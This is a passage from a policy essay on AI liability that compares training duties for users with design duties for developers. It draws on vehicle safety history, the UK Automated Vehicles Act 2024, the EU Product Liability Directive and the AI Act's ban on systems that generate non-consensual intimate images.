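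Too much liability can also drive useful suppliers away. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the increased risk for suppliers of such materials greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. The suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit might cost them, and large suppliers withdrew from the market.

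This is the best evidence for Lummis's worry about investment. A developer that sells general-purpose AI cheaply to thousands of companies might stop serving hospitals if a single claim could cost more than it earns from all its hospital customers. The comparison is weaker for a company that designs a dosing system for hospitals, because the system is the company's own product and the company can charge for the risk.

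Vaccine makers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and several left the market. In 1986, Congress limited lawsuits against them but also created a compensation programme, now financed by a tax on vaccines. The RISE Act creates no such programme. A patient whose doctor has too little insurance might go uncompensated even if everyone agreed that an AI error caused the injury.

### Recent work on AI liability

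Many developers sell their models to other companies, which build products with them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The developer decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over the price. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version, accidents cost the firms money but not the developer. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

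c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here, n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The parameter b reflects how much avoidable accidents cost, β measures how quickly more data prevents them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

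The developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what the firms gain. In the invented example, if the safer design saved the firms $60 and the developer could get only 40 percent of that through higher prices, it would gain $24, less than the design costs, and would not build it. The firms would be better off paying for the design together, but each bargains separately. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

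Tsoy also finds a similar outcome when the developer is liable, partly because the developer may pass its costs on to the firms through higher fees. Whoever pays the damages therefore may not ultimately bear the cost. This reasoning applies less well to a pharmacist, who does not negotiate with the developer and cannot charge the hospital more for taking on the risk.

Governments could also require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, this never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict standard could make firms stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one developer and one firm, weak regulation could make safety worse, so the result depends on the assumptions. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement, and does not directly count harm to consumers in its main measure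 of welfare.

Legal scholars have focused more on what each side knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging a developer's fault by the design of its system, including the system's goals, ability to predict and safeguards. If the system's logs or the developer's risk assessments showed a danger, the law would treat the developer as knowing about it. A developer could not avoid responsibility by ignoring its records, although it might keep fewer of them. The RISE Act's duty to document "known" limitations would be harder to evade if courts read "known" this way.

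The same proposal would judge users by what they knew or could have known about the system. If a user deliberately got around strong safeguards, the developer could sometimes escape liability. A training course would make more of the system's risks "knowable" to the user. But if a court required the user to have known about the particular weakness, the developer would have to show that it had disclosed that weakness before it could blame the user.

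## Laws that place the duty on the designer

Legislators can require safer design before anyone is hurt, rather than wait for a court to decide what a developer should have built. The United States did this with cars in 1966, after decades of mostly trying to improve drivers. Newer laws in the UK and the European Union apply a similar idea to self-driving cars, software and AI image generators.

### Driver education and the 1966 safety laws

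American schools began offering formal driving courses in the 1930s, and by 1967 about 1.3 million high school students were enrolled. Streetsblog USA's *Does Driver's Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025) recounts that promoters published studies reporting that the courses cut crashes and deaths by half or more, although some researchers called the courses inadequate as early as 1955.

*Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) explains that many of the favourable studies of driver education compared teenagers who had chosen to take a course with those who had not. This is a basic flaw, because careful teenagers are more likely to volunteer and would have crashed less anyway. When researchers in 1966 allowed for differences in intelligence and social class, the benefit disappeared. An employer that compared volunteers for an AI course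 with the rest of its staff would make the same mistake.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked the car industry's neglect of safety. He also criticised the government for vehicle standards so lax that, as ABC17 News puts it, drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. Engineers already knew that many injuries came from a "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car. A manufacturer can reduce these injuries by padding the dashboard or fitting a collapsible steering column, without knowing what will cause the crash.

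In September 1966, Congress passed two laws that supported safer car design and driver education. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars, and the Highway Safety Act gave states money for road safety programmes, with driver education as a priority.

### The DeKalb County trial

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, spent more than $4 million on a trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, to find out whether driver education worked. Researchers identified more than 1,700 driving behaviours, asked experts how much each mattered for safety, and built a course around the important ones. They recruited students who wanted a licence as soon as possible and randomly assigned them to three groups.

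| Group | Training | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Full course | More than 70 hours in classrooms, in simulators, on a closed track and on the road, partly at night | 5,464 |
| Minimal course | About 20 hours, plus one hour on the road | 5,430 |
| Control group | No formal course | 5,444 |

*Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983) reported that both trained groups had significantly fewer crashes and traffic violations in their first six months of licensed driving. A 2011 reanalysis estimated the early reduction in crashes at about 13 percent.

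But the trained students also got their licences sooner. Analysts who counted every student, licensed or not, found either no benefit or more crashes in the trained groups. Williams and colleagues consider this the only valid comparison, because students chose whether to get a licence, so the licensed ones were not random samples of their groups. Licensed students in the control group reported driving more, for example, so they had more opportunities to crash.

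One way of counting is relevant to a parent, who may want to know whether the course would make a teenager safer at the wheel, and the other to a legislator, who wants to know whether offering the course would reduce crashes. The trial leaves the parent's question open and gives little reason to think that offering the course would reduce crashes. The researchers had enough students to detect a difference of about 15 percent, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The minimal course also worked at least as well as the full one, which had taken much effort to design.

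NHTSA later dropped driver education from its priorities, and federal funding fell. Randomised trials in Australia, New Zealand and Sweden found no overall effect on crashes. Denmark had better results with a compulsory course, introduced in 1986, in which learners progressed to harder driving situations. Crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers the course affected and by 17 percent among older drivers. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison rather than a trial.

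A Louisiana law shows how a training requirement can reduce crashes without improving anyone's driving. From 1993, 15-year-olds who wanted a licence had to take a 26-hour course that cost several hundred dollars, while 16-year-olds needed only six hours. Crashes among 15-year-olds fell by 11 to 20 percent because about a third fewer of them got licences. Those who did get licences crashed more often than licensed 15-year-olds had before the law.

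### What vehicle standards achieved, and what the comparison proves

NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). A later report for the agency (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) examined the costs and benefits of federal vehicle standards from 1968 to 2019. According to Collision Repair Mag, it found that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and 49 million nonfatal injuries, with benefits worth $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion.

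These figures are good evidence that safer products can save many lives even while users go on making mistakes. Next to the DeKalb results, they also seem to strongly favour design, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly. NHTSA estimated the effect of its own standards, and its earlier study did not measure campaigns to change drivers' behaviour or improvements to roads.

Such estimates also vary widely with the method. Jensen describes a study by the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson that included enforcement of drink-driving and seat belt laws as well as vehicle design. Robertson estimated that these measures together prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015, more than nine times NHTSA's earlier figure. Deaths per mile driven fell by about 80 percent between 1966 and 2019, but they were already falling before 1966, and emergency medicine has also improved.

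The DeKalb trial is limited evidence against training because the control students still learned to drive from someone and had to pass the same test. It shows that a formal course added little to what students would have learned anyway, not that people can drive safely without instruction.

Seat belts also complicate the comparison, because they account for more than half the lives saved in NHTSA's earlier estimate but protect only people who wear them. The federal government required belts in new cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984. About one American in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s, and about nine in ten do now, so a duty on users was essential to the most successful safety device in the car. But that duty is much more like a lawyer's duty to look up a citation than a duty to understand AI. Buckling a belt takes two seconds, police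 can see whether someone has done it, and the belt works equally well for people who know nothing about crashes.

AI also has no general equivalent of the seat belt, which helps in a crash whatever caused it. A developer can design a system to prevent one particular error, such as the dosing system's confusion of units, but that doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a false answer on another subject.

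### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

American drivers remained to blame for their own mistakes even as cars became safer. The UK has gone further for cars that drive themselves. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge the user with dangerous driving if the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian.

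To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road, ready to step in immediately. This would exclude Tesla's Autopilot and the car Uber was testing in 2018, so neither George McGee nor Rafaela Vasquez would have had immunity. The Act therefore does little for people who supervise a partly automated car, although they are the drivers most likely to become a moral crumple zone. But it does prevent a company from getting authorisation for a "self-driving" car that needs constant human supervision.

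A self-driving car may still need to hand over control, for example when it reaches the end of a road where it can operate. It then issues a "transition demand", which starts a period for the user to take over. The government must set requirements designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who may legally be the user can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
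- the period is long enough to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

These requirements largely address Porter and colleagues' objection to expecting people to take over instantly. However, the Act does not specify how long the period lasts, so much will depend on the detailed rules.

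Once the period ends, the user normally loses the immunity and is responsible as a driver. But the user keeps it if the offence happened because the car failed to deal safely with the user's lack of response. The immunity can also cover a crash that resulted from what the car did just before the user took control, unless the user then drove less well than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances.

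Most of the other remaining duties require no understanding of AI. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so users must still be sober and licensed. They may not use a car if its dangerous state would have been obvious to a careful user when the feature was switched on. They must pay tolls, and they are responsible for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it there. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself in places or conditions it is not authorised for.

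The burden of proof is less favourable to users. A user who claims immunity has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the period for taking over had not ended. The best evidence will usually be the car's data, which the company may hold. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share information, so users' protection may depend on how well those rules work. If the dispute is over whether the car coped safely after the period ended, the user needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the user's claim beyond reasonable doubt.

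### What the authorised company answers for

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, that is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if a car commits even one traffic infraction.

The UK Parliament also made it an offence for a company to give the government false information relevant to safety, or to withhold information it was required to provide. Senior managers who consent to the offence can be guilty too. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

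These offences concern honesty rather than driving. If a car kills someone because of an error its maker did not know about and was not careless in missing, the company may lose its authorisation, but the Act does not make it guilty of dangerous driving in the user's place. Some bereaved families may find this unsatisfying, but it gives companies a strong reason to report what they know, which a rule punishing every fatal error might not.

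Under an earlier law of 2018, insurers compensate people injured by automated vehicles, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. Victims do not have to wait for fault to be settled, and the insurer can later try to recover the money from the company responsible.

No one has the new immunity yet, because the government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June that the government would present the final statement in 2027. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

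Self-driving taxis and buses have a separate permit scheme, which began on 15 May 2026. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that several companies were testing vehicles in London and hoped to carry passengers by the end of the year. Where such a vehicle has no user-in-charge, the Act will require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems, and the passenger will have no driving duties.

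From 7 January 2027, the UK will also bar companies from describing a car that still needs a driver as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to British consumers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). "Autopilot" is not on the list of protected terms, but another offence covers any business communication likely to make people think such a car can safely and legally drive itself. A company therefore could not assume that an accurate warning in the manual made up for a misleading name.

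### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

While the UK Act is mostly about who commits an offence, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers who must pay compensation, for products of all kinds. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and those on sale before then remain under the 1985 directive. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Liability is strict, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

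Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and give the examples of a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children. A developer that relied on a pharmacist to stay alert through two hundred doses would struggle to argue that a lapse in attention was unforeseeable. The example of children would also have helped a family like the Raines if their case had arisen in Europe.

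Under the directive, a court considers a product's labels and instructions, but according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the dosing system's manual had told pharmacists to watch for unit errors, this would not excuse a screen that hid the patient's weight. Tesla's argument that it had warned drivers extensively would also be weaker, although Tesla could still argue that the car was not defective. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them, so national courts may differ in how strictly they apply this principle.

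The victim's own fault can still reduce the compensation or, in a serious case, eliminate it. One example in the recitals is a person who carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A developer could similarly argue that a victim had ignored what an AI course taught them. That argument would be fair if the course had covered the particular danger and the victim could have avoided it, but the directive does not contain this test.

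The directive also makes it easier for victims to get evidence from developers. A judge can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The judge can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A developer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the updates are under its control.

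Many of the harms AI causes fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not damage to a reputation or a business. It would therefore not have helped the publishers who sued Google in Munich. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a developer may argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is only information. The injured person will then have to argue that the answer resulted from a defect in the software. Courts have not yet had to decide this under the new rules.

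In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would create a similar federal right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products rather than services, which would settle a question still open in the ChatGPT cases. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. A deployer could be liable too if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Like the RISE Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

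### The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Union added both bans in the same regulation that softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4.

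The ban covers "nudification" apps, which exist to make such images. It also covers general image generators if two conditions are met. First, the prohibited images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and users can obtain them without significant technical changes. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The developer must account for foreseeable misuse, including simple ways of getting around the safeguards.

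The recitals suggest several methods, such as removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A developer therefore could not defend a weak filter just by pointing out that competitors' filters were equally weak.

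| | AI literacy duty (Article 4) | Intimate image ban (Article 5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Support the development of its staff's AI literacy | Keep the system off the market unless it has adequate safeguards |
| Result required | No specific level of literacy for any individual | Reliable prevention of foreseeable images |
| What the deployer must do | Support its own staff's AI literacy | Not use a system for the purpose of making such images |
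| Treatment of user error | Left to training | Developer must plan for foreseeable misuse, and accidental output is not a prohibited use |

This contrast may partly reflect how different the two subjects are, so it doesn't prove that legislators took design seriously and training lightly. The ban concerns one severe and fairly well-defined harm, while Article 4 covers everything from translation software to medical devices. Legislators could describe what an image generator must not produce, but they could hardly have specified a safe output for every AI system.

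The ban also suits the way this harm happens. The person in the image has no control over the system and may not know that it exists. A user who deliberately makes such an image already understands what the system can do, so an AI course would not stop them. Often only the developer can both foresee the harm and easily prevent it. The ban holds developers responsible for missing safeguards, and users responsible only for images they set out to make. A business that uses an unsafe generator to make ordinary advertisements therefore does not breach the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image.

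A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, but Article 4 has no comparable fine of its own. However, the new regulation lets the Commission's AI Office fine companies under its direct supervision for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them, which seems to include Article 4. The image ban took effect too recently for anyone to know how authorities will enforce it.

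### Cost and lost features

Safer design costs money, and developers will pass some of the cost on to customers. NHTSA's figures put the benefits of vehicle standards at about 17 times their cost, so the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the agency had overestimated them tenfold. But that ratio is an average across all the standards, and some individual requirements may have cost more than they saved. A safer AI design can also cost more than it saves, particularly if cheap training already prevents most of the harm.

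Developers also cannot yet prevent some errors, such as a chatbot's false statements. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court could decide that an occasional false statement does not make a chatbot defective, because people may not be entitled to expect it to be perfectly truthful. The directive also normally gives developers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would not cover false statements, because every developer knows that chatbots make them.

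Developers may also remove useful features, or delay releasing them, to avoid liability. An image generator that refused every request involving nudity would be safe under Article 5 but useless for some medical illustrations. To limit this, the regulation excludes cartoons, medical uses with consent and nude images that do not depict an identifiable person. Developers may still block more than the regulation requires, because an over-cautious filter loses them some customers while a missed image could cost them millions.

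Delaying self-driving cars could lead to avoidable deaths. The UK government's consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), cites research by the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles of driving in the United States. It therefore proposes that self-driving cars should drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human, and argues that a higher standard would delay the benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one and others because they doubted that cars could meet it.

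The proposal seems a reasonable answer to the fear that design duties require perfection. A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, who is sometimes tired or distracted. But Waymo's results come from American cities, and the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced they would apply to London's more complicated streets.

### Careless users and small developers

If designers carry more of the responsibility, users may take less care. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit and put pedestrians at greater risk. Later research has generally found a smaller effect, and a complete cancellation is hard to believe given how far deaths per mile fell. But the worry is reasonable, particularly for AI systems so reliable that people stop checking them.

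The new laws deal with this by keeping duties that users can carry out. A drunk user-in-charge still commits an offence, as does someone who deliberately makes an intimate image of a classmate, and an injured person who ignored an obvious danger may receive less compensation. These rules don't excuse carelessness in general, but they treat some lapses as predictable. The UK consultation describes human error as inevitable, but deaths and serious injuries as preventable through better roads and vehicles. A designer who plans for a lapse also protects the people around the careless user.

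Small companies have a stronger complaint, because a large developer can spread the cost of testing and lawyers over many more customers. EU legislators have made several concessions to them. The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for smaller firms. The Product Liability Directive lets a small software company and a manufacturer that uses its software agree that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from the company if the software proves defective. Neither concession reduces what an injured person can claim, which seems right, since a defective dosing system does the same damage regardless of the size of the company that designed it.

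Open-source developers let anyone copy and change their software, so they have less control after release than a company that runs its system on its own servers. They cannot withdraw copies already downloaded, and they may never find out how people use them. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. The Article 5 ban has no such exemption. However, which corrections are reasonable under the ban depends partly on how the developer releases the system, and the developer is not responsible for images that can be produced only through significant technical modification.

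This last condition may cause the most difficulty. Users can often delete an output filter from downloaded software by changing a few lines of code, and a regulator might not consider that a significant modification. Open-source developers may therefore need to remove harmful material from the training data, which is harder for users to reverse but has to happen before release. A volunteer project may not be able to afford that, and some projects may decide not to release an image generator. That would benefit people whose faces would otherwise have appeared in such images, but other people would lose a tool they would have used lawfully.
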